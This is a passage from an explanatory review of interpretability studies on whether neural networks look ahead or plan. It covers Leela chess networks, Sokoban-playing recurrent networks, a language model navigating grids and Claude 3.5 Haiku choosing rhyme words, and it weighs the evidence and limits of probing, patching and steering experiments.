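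The commenter answered that the argument didn't need a sharp boundary, only a kind of pattern recognition that would produce the same results. They proposed a test in which a network learns both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, with one tactic left out of the checkmate examples. If the network could look ahead, it should still predict checkmates that use that tactic, because it would know the moves and could assess the final position. Jenner expected the outcome to depend on how broad the missing tactic was and how much computation the two tasks shared.

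The commenter is right that the patching and probing results don't establish a general procedure for calculating new positions. Cruz also says the experiments cannot settle whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. But the objection is weaker against the more modest definition of look-ahead. To use the pattern, the network has to represent what a rook on h4 would do, and it does this partly with heads that trace rook moves in general. It therefore represents a later move, even if this works only in a narrow range of positions.

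### Forgotten puzzles

These experiments all used positions in which Leela's top choice was a good move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) studied what happens when its top choice is not a good move. They adapted the logit lens to Leela by running the network up to a chosen layer, zeroing out everything later layers would add, and passing the result to the policy head.

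The readouts could be used to play chess. When the researchers had the layers play each other, the first layer earned a rating of about 600, the middle layers about 1,000, the second-to-last layer 1,670 and the complete network 2,268.

In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They applied the filters that Jenner and colleagues had used, but to forgotten puzzles instead of solved ones. They also kept only puzzles where Leela gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones.

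In one of them, a rook sacrifice on g7 wins the opponent's queen. The sacrifice had a probability of 81% after layer 12, 51% after layer 13 and 32% in the final output, where a quiet king move had 53%. This was typical of the forgotten puzzles. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and Leela's top move was a quiet one in 68.3%. Nearly half of the correct lines ended in checkmate.

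The researchers then repeated the original tests to see whether look-ahead had failed. Patching the third move's square had an unusually large effect in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles suitable for the test. Removing the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The same mechanism was at work, but its effects were somewhat smaller.

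Look-ahead may not have produced every solution that later disappeared. The rook sacrifice was already the favourite after the first layer, with 53%, and early layers tend to favour captures of any kind. Since 77.9% of the correct moves in forgotten puzzles are captures, an intermediate layer can pick the right move simply by favouring captures.

Sandmann and colleagues tested this on 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the network still ranked the correct move first at the second-to-last layer. When they removed the one weight in L12H12, the correct move lost first place in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they removed all the head's other weights. Also removing the corresponding weight in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%. They treat these figures as minimums because information can travel by other routes. Look-ahead was therefore necessary for a substantial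 share of the intermediate solutions, but the experiments do not show that it was necessary for most of them.

### What the value head shows

Sandmann and colleagues also compared the position after the correct move with the position after the move Leela selected. The value head rated the first position higher in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. It evaluated these positions in separate forward passes, after the move had been made, so the result does not show that the network had identified the winning move when it selected another.

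Before the correct move, the value head gave an average 21.6% chance of winning and a 36.3% chance of losing. After the move, the chance of winning rose to 75.6%. In the rook puzzle, it rose from 20% to 99.5%. So both the value head and the policy head missed the win in the original positions. Even in solved puzzles, the average chance of winning rose from 63.0% before the correct move to 88.6% after it, so the network evaluates a winning line much better once the first move has been played.

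The researchers checked whether the value head's estimates fit the moves that the network was inclined to play. If they do, the value of a position should satisfy

V(position) = Σ p(move) × V(position after the move), summed over all legal moves.

For forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gave a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the 21.6% the value head gave directly. More than half of the 23.0% came from the correct move, which still had an average probability of about 17%. The missed win therefore affected the evaluation roughly in proportion to how likely the network was to play it.

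### How caution overrides the solution

Since Leela tended to replace sacrifices with quiet moves, the researchers suspected a learned preference for safety. To measure it, they used formulas from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, that score features of a position such as king safety. For each layer, they averaged the change in a score that each legal move would cause, weighted by the probability the layer gave that move. Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

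They then steered the network against this tendency. The most effective direction, added at layer 13, reduced the emphasis on countering the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share Leela solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. At the best strength, the network newly solved 519 puzzles and lost 129 it had previously solved. The same intervention recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose the intervention. Random directions helped far less.

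Puzzles reward aggression, so this result needs some care in interpretation. In the general set, the steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than uncover hidden solutions. Another test supports an override more directly. The team steered towards aggression at layer 2 and followed the correct move through the rest of the network. In the puzzles this recovered, the middle layers changed little, and about three quarters of the improvement came in the final layer. The steering worked mainly by weakening the final layer's usual effect on the correct move.

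The last layer is useful overall. If Leela played the move ranked highest at the second-to-last layer instead, it would get the first move right in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles, but it would miss 23.3% of the puzzles it now solves. Leela's training objective did not require the quiet move either, since the search that Leela learned to imitate would have favoured the correct move in 99.4% of forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that caution helps the network in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where it is wrong. They found forgotten puzzles in every Leela network they examined, but ran the causal tests on only one.

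Search can correct the error. The full engine found the right first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when limited to eight positions, and in 99.1% when limited to 2,048. Search places the sacrifice on the board and evaluates the resulting position, where the value head is most reliable. Without search, the network has to choose a move before it can evaluate that position.

A represented outcome can thus influence a choice without deciding it. In one forgotten checkmate in two, the correct first move, a sacrifice, had a probability of 88% after layer 12 but only 5.8% in the final output. Removing the L12H12 weight lowered the 5.8% to 1.0%, so the later move was still raising the first move's probability, but other influences were stronger. Whether or not the checkmate was ever an aim, a researcher who found it inside the network and predicted the sacrifice would have been wrong.

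The steering experiment shows how strongly those other influences affect the network's choice of move. The researchers computed a single direction from ordinary positions and added it in every puzzle, so it could not have contained information about where any particular checkmate was. In most forgotten puzzles, making the network less cautious in this way was enough for it to play the winning move.

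## Plans over many moves in Sokoban networks

The chess experiments traced the influence of one later move at a time, and Leela computes everything afresh for each position. A plan involves more, because it is a represented sequence of future actions that a network builds up, can revise and uses to choose its next action. Look-ahead requires only that a later move affect the present one, but the steps of a plan also have to fit together, like the pushes that take a box across a room, and the same representation has to guide the later steps when the network reaches them.

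The best evidence for plans in this sense comes from networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, call any sequence of future actions a plan. They say that a network causally represents a plan if a simple model m, such as a probe, can read it from the network's current state, and if changing that state changes the actions to match. The first condition is

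a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k), for later times k > t,

where z_t is the network's state now, s_k is the position in the game at time k, and a_k is the network's action at that time. Because m also receives the later position, the plan doesn't have to be a numbered list of moves. It can consist of instructions attached to places, such as "if a box is on this square, push it right". Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, also require the network to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences, which is harder to test.

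### Sokoban and the DRC network

In the version of Sokoban that both teams used, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 area with walls. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single push can make a level unsolvable many moves before the failure becomes obvious.

The order of the pushes matters too. In one level that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, the network pushed a box one square to the right, then cut off a third box by trying to bring a second to its target. When it had extra time before its first move, it placed the second box first and solved the level.

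The network is a DRC, or Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learned Sokoban by reinforcement learning, in which actions that lead to reward become more likely, and it has no built-in simulator for trying out moves. Each of its three layers keeps a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. A layer updates every square with the same kernels, which are small tables of weights applied to the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours. Most information therefore spreads one square per update, although a separate pathway gives each layer summaries of the whole board.

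Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times. Researchers call each run a tick. Its memory carries over between ticks and between moves, so the network can build on what it has already computed.

Researchers can give a DRC more time by showing it the same position repeatedly without letting it move. For the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. On the levels that the network solved only with these extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early when it didn't have them.

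The network also gained time without help by pacing in a circle before touching any box, even though it loses 0.1 points for every step. Most of these circles began in the first five moves, and giving the network six thinking steps removed about three quarters of the early ones. When the researchers replaced each circle with the same number of thinking steps, the network went on to make the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They conclude that most of the pacing is deliberate. The results show that pacing gives the network useful computing time, but there is little sign that the network represents that it is pacing. A probe for whether the player was currently pacing had an F1 score of 31%, compared with 13% for always giving the same answer.

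### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC of the same size and probed it for two concepts, each of which labels every square up, down, left, right or never. The first concept is the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, with "never" meaning that the player won't do so later in the game. The second is the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square, with "never" used in the same way. The researchers could assign the correct labels only after a game had finished, because they depend on what the network went on to do.

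Each linear probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square. These probes predicted both concepts far better than probes given the board itself. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network seems to store each piece of the plan at the square it concerns. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. Taufeeque and colleagues could read at least 90% of box moves from their own network 50 steps before they happened.

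The arrows also changed before the player had moved. Bush and colleagues kept the player still for the first five steps of 1,000 games and read the plan after each of the 15 ticks. The plan increasingly matched the network's eventual behaviour, although the board stayed the same. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, until they met.

The arrows sometimes changed from one route to another. In one level, they first led a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the player from reaching another box and target. A few ticks later, they showed a longer route that kept the corridor clear. In other levels, the arrows led two boxes to the same target before one of them was redirected to a free one. When the researchers placed a new wall across a planned route during the game, the network rerouted the box. Some accounts treat this kind of rerouting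 as a mark of goal-directedness. The network was less consistent when the researchers removed a wall to open a shortcut, switching to the shortcut in three of the five published examples and keeping to the old route in the other two.

Bush and colleagues see these revisions as evidence that the network evaluates its plans. But they chose the examples from levels they had designed for the purpose, so we don't know how often such revisions happen. The arrows also cannot show why a route disappeared. The network may have predicted that the route would fail, or the replacement may simply have become stronger.

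### Changing the route

To test whether the arrows guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the network take the long one. The routes were for the player in one set of levels and for a box in the other. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

The researchers steered the network by adding the probe's direction for "never" to its activations at each square on the short route. They also added an arrow at the square where the long route began. They counted a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random directions of similar strength.

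| Layer changed | Player's route, probe direction | Player's route, random direction | Box's route, probe direction | Box's route, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The box result in layer 3 is the most convincing. Random directions for the player's route averaged about 30% success, but they varied so much that at least one of them must have worked in most levels. Disturbing the short route in almost any way may sometimes be enough to send the player round the other way. Sending a box the long way round in layer 3 took a much more specific change. The researchers had supplied only the first arrow of the long route, so the network had to fill in the rest. In the examples they show, the new arrows trace the longer path.

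In these levels, both routes led to a solution. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a stricter test on difficult standard levels, where many alternative pushes would be disastrous. Changing the box arrow at a square changed the push to match in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously trapping the box. Changing the player's arrows worked much less often, in 7.1% of cases on average and 20.7% at best. The player's path mostly follows from where the boxes have to go, so the box arrows seem to be the main part of the plan. When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually replaced the inferior plan they had imposed with a better one.

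### How a path grows and how it is dropped

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that they could read the plan without probes. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel stores one number for every square on the board. In a "box right" channel, a high number on a square means that a box there will be pushed right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 held parts of a box's or the player's path, and the researchers call these path channels.

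Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves further ahead. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. The network keeps the later push in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over, then moves it to a short-term channel.

When the researchers erased the information the path channels had stored from earlier moves, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the two groups differ in size, the researchers also repeated the test on 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the share fell by 41.3%.

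Because the plan sits in individual channels, the researchers could read off from the weights how one part of it affects the next. Leaving out turns and some of the network's internal controls, the update for a "box right" channel works roughly as follows:

new r(x) = S[ a·r(x) + f·r(x − 1) + b·r(x + 1) + e(x) − w·d(x) ].

Here r(x) is the channel's activity at square x, counting from left to right, and S keeps the result within limits. The term e(x) comes from the board and is positive next to boxes and targets, which starts a path, and negative at obstacles. The weight f extends the path forward, since activity on one square raises activity on the square to its right. The weight b extends it backward from a target in the same way. The researchers call the tables that hold these weights plan extension kernels. Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which produces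 turns. Their weights are smaller, so a path tends to continue straight until something stops it.

The same weights can remove a path. If a path runs into a wall, the activity there becomes negative, and f and b spread the negative value along the path as they do positive ones. In one large level, a path growing backward from the target went straight on at a junction and reached a dead end. Negative values spread back to the junction and weakened the path, and a branch that led to a solution grew in its place. To check this explanation, the researchers forced the activity at the dead end to be positive. The network then kept the bad path and drew it through the wall. In a larger test on 512 levels, the same intervention stopped the network from erasing a path in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9% in short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

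The last term in the formula, w·d(x), represents competition between directions at the same square. The activity of the other directions, d(x), suppresses "right", and vice versa. The researchers built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both paths were visible after the first ticks. The "down" path was slightly stronger, and it suppressed the other during the next move. When they removed the connections between the two channels, both paths stayed active.

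The network usually chooses the shorter route because a path grows a limited distance per tick, so the shorter one tends to connect first. It doesn't compare the lengths of complete routes. The researchers started the network with two partly drawn paths, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target, and it chose the longer one. When they left three squares to fill in on the longer path and two on the shorter one, it chose the shorter.

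These findings change the answer to whether the network searches. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and select the best, because they could find neither simultaneous plans nor a value for each. The later work shows that alternative paths do coexist for a few ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues now liken a path's activity to a value, because targets strengthen the path and obstacles weaken it. This is a kind of evaluation, but it happens square by square, and they have not found a point at which the network compares whole plans.

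The formula also predicts where the network should fail. If each square passes on slightly less activity than it receives, a long enough path will fade out. The network could solve zigzag levels up to 15 × 15 squares but no larger. Multiplying the weights that update its memory by 1.2 let it solve levels up to 25 × 25 without retraining.

The researchers found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks that they trained separately. They still cannot explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why a small change to an obstacle's shape sometimes changes the plan. In one level from the 2024 paper, the network keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target until time runs out.

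### One level, from first guess to settled plan

Bush and colleagues designed a level in which a network corrects its plan before making its first move. A corridor 14 squares long has a box and a target at its far end, and its only entrance is also a target. A second box is just below the entrance, and the player is just below that box. Moving up one square would push the second box onto the entrance target, but it would also seal the corridor, so the player could never reach the first box.

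After the first three ticks, the arrows show the player stepping straight up into the box. If the network has to act at this point, it makes that move and fails.

If it has to wait instead, a second set of arrows develops at the far end of the corridor and grows backward, towards the entrance. These arrows show the player's route to the distant box. For a while, the two parts of the plan conflict, because one blocks the corridor and the other passes through it.

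When the backward route reaches the entrance, the arrows near the player change. The plan is now to push the nearby box to the right, out of the way, and walk into the corridor, leaving the target at the entrance for later. With five thinking steps, the network follows this plan and solves the level.

If the correction depends on a route growing back to the entrance, longer corridors should take more time, and they did. The researchers made 80 levels for each of several corridor lengths and counted how many thinking steps the network needed to solve at least half of them. It needed none for corridors of two squares, two for ten squares and three for fourteen. The delay alone would not prove that the network plans backward, because any information about the far box takes longer to travel down a longer corridor. But the arrows show that the information travelling down the corridor is a route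 for the player to follow.

### A language model on a grid

A DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, which makes its plans unusually easy to find. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for something similar in the OpenAI language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a grid as text, with symbols for the walls, its position and the goal. It reasoned in writing and then gave one move, and the next prompt showed the updated grid.

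The share of the model's moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97.3% on 7 × 7 grids to 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. But when there was a key and no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. So even when the model reached the goal, the goal may not have been the only thing affecting its route.

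The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A probe with a hidden layer identified about 70% to 75% of squares correctly, while a linear probe identified only 39%. The reconstructed maps placed the player and the goal in roughly the right area but showed walls poorly. On average, 57.9% of the model's inefficient moves would have been efficient on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the model's mistakes come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

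That inference is uncertain, because a reconstructed map contains the probe's errors as well as the model's. For most grid sizes, the model's moves fitted the true grid better than they fitted the map that was supposed to represent its beliefs. Many moves that looked wrong on the map were right on the true grid.

They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves at once. It predicted the next move with 66.5% accuracy from activations after the reasoning, compared with 41.5% from activations before it. The best decoder got the first five moves all correct in only 7.3% of cases, using activations from before the reasoning. Random guessing would do so in about 0.1% of cases, but that is easy to beat because a player heading for a goal often moves in the same direction several times in a row. The model also reasons again before every move, so a decoder might predict the fifth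 move from the layout of the grid even if the model had not yet chosen it.

To test for causal effects, the researchers used activation patching between pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the player or the goal and required different moves. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, which included the positions where the probes had worked. Patching all layers did change the move, but only at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid description is close to giving the model a different grid, and doing so just before the answer may only copy over a move the model has already chosen. Neither result shows that the reconstructed map or the decoded sequence of moves guided the model, and Arghal and colleagues leave that question open.

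## How Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme word before writing the line

The grid experiments left open whether a plan guided the language model's moves. Lindsey and colleagues have stronger evidence from verse, where they could change the word a line was going to end with and see whether the rest of the line changed. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and a first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model took its most probable token at each step and added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

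Claude 3.5 Haiku could have produced the rhyme in two ways. It could have improvised, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then choosing a last word that both rhymed and made sense. Or it could have planned, selecting possible last words before it started the line and then writing a line that led to one of them.

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers set out to show that the model didn't plan. They expected to find two parallel paths meeting at the last word, one that made it rhyme and one that made it fit the meaning.

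### From "it" to "rabbit"

To find the circuit, the researchers started from the output "rabbit" and traced back through the transcoder features that contributed to it. Much of the circuit was at the line break, a separate token between the two lines.

The chain begins at "it", the last word of the first line, where features activate other features for rhymes with "eet", "it" or "et". At the line break, these rhyme features activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". Once the model has written "starving", the candidate features activate another group that raises the score of "rabbit" as the next token. The full circuit also has features for parts of possible endings, such as the "ab" sound in "grab".

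The word "rabbit" isn't in the prompt, so its features, unlike a state for the sound "it", can't be a memory of a word the model has just read. The rabbit features might still be active only because carrots suggest rabbits as a topic. The researchers had to change the features to find out what they did.

### Changing the last word

Lindsey and colleagues made these interventions in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, at the line break. In one set of tests, the prompt already included the second line up to "starving", so the model chose only the last word. In another, the prompt stopped at the line break and the model wrote the whole second line, 500 times for each intervention. The table gives their main results.

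| Change at the line break | Ending after "like a starving" | Last word when the model writes the whole line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6%, bandit 3% | it 30%, gift 1%, bit 1% |
| Suppress both, inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |
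| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21%, lamb 5% | blabber 5%, grabber 4%, bar 3% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme, inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% | glee 14%, see 5%, be 3% |

The middle column supports the chain in the diagram. Suppressing the rhyme features cut the activity of the "rabbit" and "habit" features to less than a tenth of its normal level. The model then ended the line with "jaguar" or "cobra", which fit the line's meaning but don't rhyme with "grab it". When the researchers injected a different rhyme, the model ended the line with an animal that fit the new rhyme.

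Suppressing "rabbit" alone left the "habit" features at 98% of their normal activity, so "habit" took over without growing stronger. In the Sokoban networks, by contrast, competing paths suppress each other, and one strengthens when the other weakens.

"Like a starving habit" makes little sense because the model had originally written "like a starving" before "rabbit", and the prompt kept those words in place. These tests can show forward planning, because a state at the line break affects a word several tokens later, but they can't show backward planning.

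The researchers also moved the intervention along the prompt one token at a time, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green" with a feature they had found in a different poem. The probability of "green" rose only when they intervened at the line break.

This result is important because a feature that only made "green" more likely as the next word should have worked best just before the last word. The suppression half of the test is weaker evidence, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the line break, so there was nothing to suppress elsewhere. The test also covers only one poem, and Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation*, points out that nobody outside Anthropic, which owns both the model and the transcoder, has checked it from end to end.

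### The word "like"

The test for the invented couplet was whether interfering with a state for "rabbit" would make "like" less probable. Lindsey and colleagues ran roughly this experiment on the real couplet.

They first traced the causes of "like". The same "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a", and these promoted "like". The researchers then gave the model the second line up to "His hunger was" and suppressed the "rabbit" features. The model finished the line with "a powerful habit".

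So interfering with the model's internal state for one word changed a word three places earlier, and the new words suited the new ending. Unlike any of the probing results, this meets the definition of planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*.

It is harder to say how much "rabbit" normally contributes to "like". The researchers set the "rabbit" features to minus ten times their usual value, which pushes the model away from rabbits, whereas removing the features would only leave it without a plan to mention one. They report the new completion but not how far the probability of "like" fell. The diagram estimates the normal contribution, but only for the substitute network.

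### Rebuilding the whole line

The last column of the table is the best test of backward planning, because the model was free to choose every word. When the researchers injected "green", it wrote lines such as "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green" and "freeing it from the garden's green". The second line mentions a garden, which gives "green" something to refer to. "Green" was the last word in 73% of lines, even though the researchers used a smaller multiplier for the "green" feature than in the fixed-line test (5 instead of 15).

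"Rabbit" was the last word of only 22% of ordinary lines, although the model had produced it by always taking the most probable token. Another 34% ended in "it", as in "A tasty treat, he was gonna stab it". There the phrase "stab it" rhymes with "grab it", so the line's target may have been a phrase or a sound, and a count of last words can't show which.

In the TIME report *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, Perrigo describes "habit" as the model's next choice after the researchers suppressed "rabbit". That is right when the start of the line is fixed. When the model wrote the whole line, suppressing "rabbit" also reduced the share of lines ending in "habit", from 34% to 26%. Lines ending in "it" gained ten percentage points, and the rest of the lost share went to less common words. Perhaps the "rabbit" features also help with lines that end in "habit", such as "A rabbit's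 most desired habit", but nobody has tested this.

The printed lines give mixed evidence on whether these features represent a line's ending or just its topic. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model could still write "The rabbit knew he really craved it", so the intervention had removed "rabbit" as the ending but not as the subject. With "green" injected, however, some lines that didn't end in "green" had the word in the middle, as in "to him it looked green and not red", so in those lines the feature seems to have worked more like a topic.

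### Twenty-five more poems

To see whether this worked beyond one couplet, Lindsey and colleagues tested 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting either "rabbit" or "green". The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Neither word would be a likely ending for most poems, so chance can't explain much of the result.

The figure is based only on last words, though, and a line can end in the right word without leading up to it. One of the published successes begins "Boxes of books, a reader's delight". Without intervention, the model's second line was "Stacked to the ceiling, a bibliophile's might". When the researchers injected "rabbit", it wrote "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit". The words "hop and bounce" clearly lead up to "rabbit", and nothing in the first line suggests hopping or bouncing.

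Another poem is about a bot named Claude, "Whose responses were never flawed". With "green" injected, the model instead wrote "who tried to be helpful and green". The line ends with the injected word, but "helpful" doesn't lead up to "green", so a model that had added the word at the last moment might have written the same line.

The researchers list a third example, "Soft and slow like a timid hare", among the successes for "rabbit", although it doesn't end in the injected word. It would be a success if the target was a kind of animal, but they describe the 70% as a count of words, and by that standard it is a failure.

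None of the printed lines with an injected word rhymes with the line before it. This fits the diagram, in which the rhyme helps select the candidates at the line break. Injecting a word skips that step, and the model apparently has no later check strong enough to reject a word that doesn't rhyme. A person who had planned to end on "green" after "light" would probably notice that the words don't rhyme and start again.

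### Limits of the method

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some words, or that the model doesn't always plan. The 25-poem test can't settle this, because it shows that the model can usually write towards a target it is given, but not that it usually chooses one itself.

The couplet was also selected from the quarter or so of prompts on which the method worked well, and the researchers describe their published examples as a biased sample. But they chose the couplet before running the interventions, so the test results didn't influence the choice.

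Another problem is that the substitute network in the diagrams can match the original's output on a prompt but compute it differently. To check for this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues made the same small changes to both networks and compared the effects (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers.

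In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on a toy network whose true workings they knew. The transcoder represented a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. It reproduced the network's behaviour but misrepresented how the network computed it, and the training penalty that keeps few features active encouraged this error. The paper also reports preliminary signs of similar discrepancies in real language models.

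The path from "it" to "rabbit" may therefore have steps that the diagram leaves out. I don't expect this to overturn the main finding, because the interventions changed what Claude itself wrote.

The diagrams also take the attention weights as given, so they don't fully explain the timing of the plan. The "rabbit" features are present from the line break onwards, but they promote "like" after "was" and promote "rabbit" only after "starving". Something has to control this switch. The diagram for "like" includes features for approaching the end of a rhyming line, which may be part of the answer, but the diagrams don't show what makes the model attend to the line break at the right moment.

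Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs, meaning that the studies show a mechanism at work in particular contexts but not how common it is. The rhyming study covers one lightweight model, released in October 2024, and attempts to find the same mechanism in open models have had mixed results.

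## Whether other language models write toward a target word

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the couplet experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they have looked for the same kind of planning in open models, which anyone can download. Their reports seem to contradict each other. Maar and colleagues found planning in all 23 models they tested. Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and found no planning.

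Gemma-2-2B finished the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The researchers found no feature that both represented a later word and affected the words leading up to it. Some of the features that produced "habit" responded to sounds such as "et", and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab" or "must". The features that promoted "habit" itself had an effect only when the model was about to write it, so the model seems to have improvised on this prompt.

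The reports conflict less than they first appear to, because some of the targets were one word away and others a whole line away, and the researchers intervened at different places in the text.

### Choosing "a" or "an"

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen tested their minimal example of planning, in which a model writes "an" rather than "a" because of a coming word such as "accountant". They used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an", to test five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters.

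The two smallest models always wrote "a". The middle sizes did better, and the 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. A second task used prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which called for "is" if one animal remained and "are" otherwise. The small models could subtract but didn't use the result to choose the verb. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

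In the 14B model, transcoder features for "accountant" were active at the end of the prompt, and they activated other features that promote "an". On prompts a model had answered correctly, setting the features for the coming noun to zero made "an" less likely. On prompts it had answered incorrectly, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a". The models write "a" by default, so information about the coming noun matters mainly when the default is wrong.

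Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the effect arose only because the direction for "accountant" happened to resemble the one for "an". They repeated the interventions while holding every other feature at its original value. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the features now did harm as often as good, so most of the influence seems to pass through the features for "an". The model might instead treat "an accountant" as one long word, but they consider this less plausible for "is 1", where they found the same pattern.

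Results in other languages were mixed. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread", and which word is used depends on the noun. In ten such sentences, replacing the features for one upcoming noun with those for another produced the second noun's measure word in up to 52.2% of cases. A similar test on the Spanish articles "el" and "la" had little effect, mainly because the models had few features for the upcoming nouns.

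Maar and colleagues took pairs of nouns such as "elephant" and "whale" and, near the end of a question about one, steered the model towards the other. The new noun became more common in the answers, and the balance of "a" and "an" shifted to match. The effect on "a" and "an" appeared in models as small as 1 billion parameters.

This is compatible with the failures of the smaller Qwen3 models, because shifting how often a model writes "an" is easier than getting it to choose "an" reliably. Maar and colleagues also kept only questions that were easy for small models, and began each prompt with two worked answers, one containing "a" and the other "an". Hanna and Ameisen had also seen the beginnings of the mechanism in the 4B and 8B models, which had far fewer active features for the coming noun when they failed to write "an" than when they succeeded.

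In a smaller experiment, Maar and colleagues asked Gemma3 27B how many keys were left after someone with seven lost four. Steering at the question mark made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. In this example, the verb alone did not lead to the "1", since the model never wrote "1" when the researchers put "is" into the prompt without steering.

### Targets further ahead in code

Python programs have targets that are several tokens away. Nainani and colleagues took 60 basic programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B could solve after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Using their criteria, they classified 13 tasks as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the other 36 undecided.

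One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. Python counts from zero, so the second item is number 1. The model wrote a comma after the name of the list, and the "1" came eight tokens later, in an instruction to sort by that item. When the researchers suppressed a feature for "1" before the comma, the model closed the bracket instead and left out the instruction, and the program failed its tests. The comma is useful only if more follows, so this is a reasonable example of an early token that prepares for a later one.

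Another of their examples is less convincing. The task was to compute a tetrahedral number, for which the formula is

T(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6.

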